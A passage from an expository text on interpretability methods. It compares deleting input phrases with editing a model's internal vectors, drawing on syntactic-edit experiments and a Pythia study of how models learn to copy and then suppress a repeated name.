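| Between prepositional phrase and main clause, to an earlier place | 100%, 100% | 3%, 7% |
| Between relative clause and main clause, to a later place | 98%, 100% | 4%, 38% |
| Between relative clause and main clause, to an earlier place | 98%, 100% | 39%, 61% |

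The edits clearly depended on structure for prepositional phrases, but the evidence is mixed for relative clauses, where the wrong edit worked up to 61% of the time. When GPT-OSS had to make the sentences passive instead, the wrong edit nearly always failed, except in one case where it worked 53% of the time.

McCoy and colleagues also tried editing only the vectors of the word they wanted to change. This worked almost as well for replacing a word, but much less well for moving one. Information about a word's identity seems to be mostly in that word's own vectors, while information about structure seems to be spread over the vectors of the words that follow.

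All the sentences came from a small artificial grammar, and the researchers supplied the list of positions. The same edits might not work on ordinary prose, where the relevant positions are harder to list. The success criterion is still strong, because a vector edit must have the same effect as a specific change to the text, so a reader can check what the model should have answered.

### What each kind of edit can locate

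The table sets deletion beside vector edits in general.

| | Deleting a phrase | Editing vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Held fixed | The model and all the other words | The text and, if the edit is selective, everything else in the vector |
| What can go wrong | Length, word positions and overlap change, and the sentence may become odd | Related information changes too, a second copy survives, or the vector matches no possible text |
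| Can people judge the result? | Yes, by reading it | Only through the model's output or a text made from the vector |
| What an effect points to | A phrase in the input | A layer, a word position or a direction |

Human judgment matters most when a researcher wants to call a model's answer a mistake. SufficientFacts relies on people reading the shortened evidence. The vector studies used other standards to determine the right output, a rule of English grammar for AlterRep and a second sentence for the GPT-OSS edits. Without either, a changed output shows that the edit had an effect but not whether the effect was appropriate.

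The last row of the table is the main reason to edit vectors. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, note that changing a word in the input tests whether a model is sensitive to it but does not identify where or how the model uses the information. Their experiments first test sensitivity, then examine where and how the information is used. They studied Pythia, a family of open models with saved copies from throughout training, on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct continuation is "Mary", but early in training the models go through a phase in which they prefer "John".

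In the model with 2.8 billion parameters, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the second "John" with a third name and measured the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". The edit raised this difference by 0.456 during the early phase of training and lowered it by 4.076 at the end. The repetition therefore hurts the model early in training and helps it at the end. The text edit reveals this reversal but does not show what changed inside the model.

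In the smallest of their main models, with 160 million parameters, they left the text unchanged and replaced the vectors at the second "John" in three of the layers. The difference rose by 0.953 in the early phase and fell by 4.123 at the end. The effect of the same kind of replacement at the first "John", at "Mary" or at a neutral word never reversed direction, so the reversal is specific to the second "John". But random vectors of the same length had almost the same effects (0.920 and −4.126) as vectors from a sentence with another name. Disrupting the position was enough to produce the reversal, so the experiment could not show which information there mattered.

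To identify the information, Dahiya and Blondin used a narrower edit. They selected a set of attention heads that favoured the wrong name and changed only what those heads read at the first "John", substituting the other name. The heads' contribution moved towards the substituted name, which is good evidence that they copy whichever name they read. Dahiya and Blondin then found the head that most suppresses the repeated name in the finished model. This head gave less than 1% of its attention to the second "John" in the early phase, compared with 93% at the end. Putting its final weights into the early model closed 35% of the gap between the early and final scores. So the model copies the repeated name before it learns to suppress it, though this head accounts for only part of the recovery.
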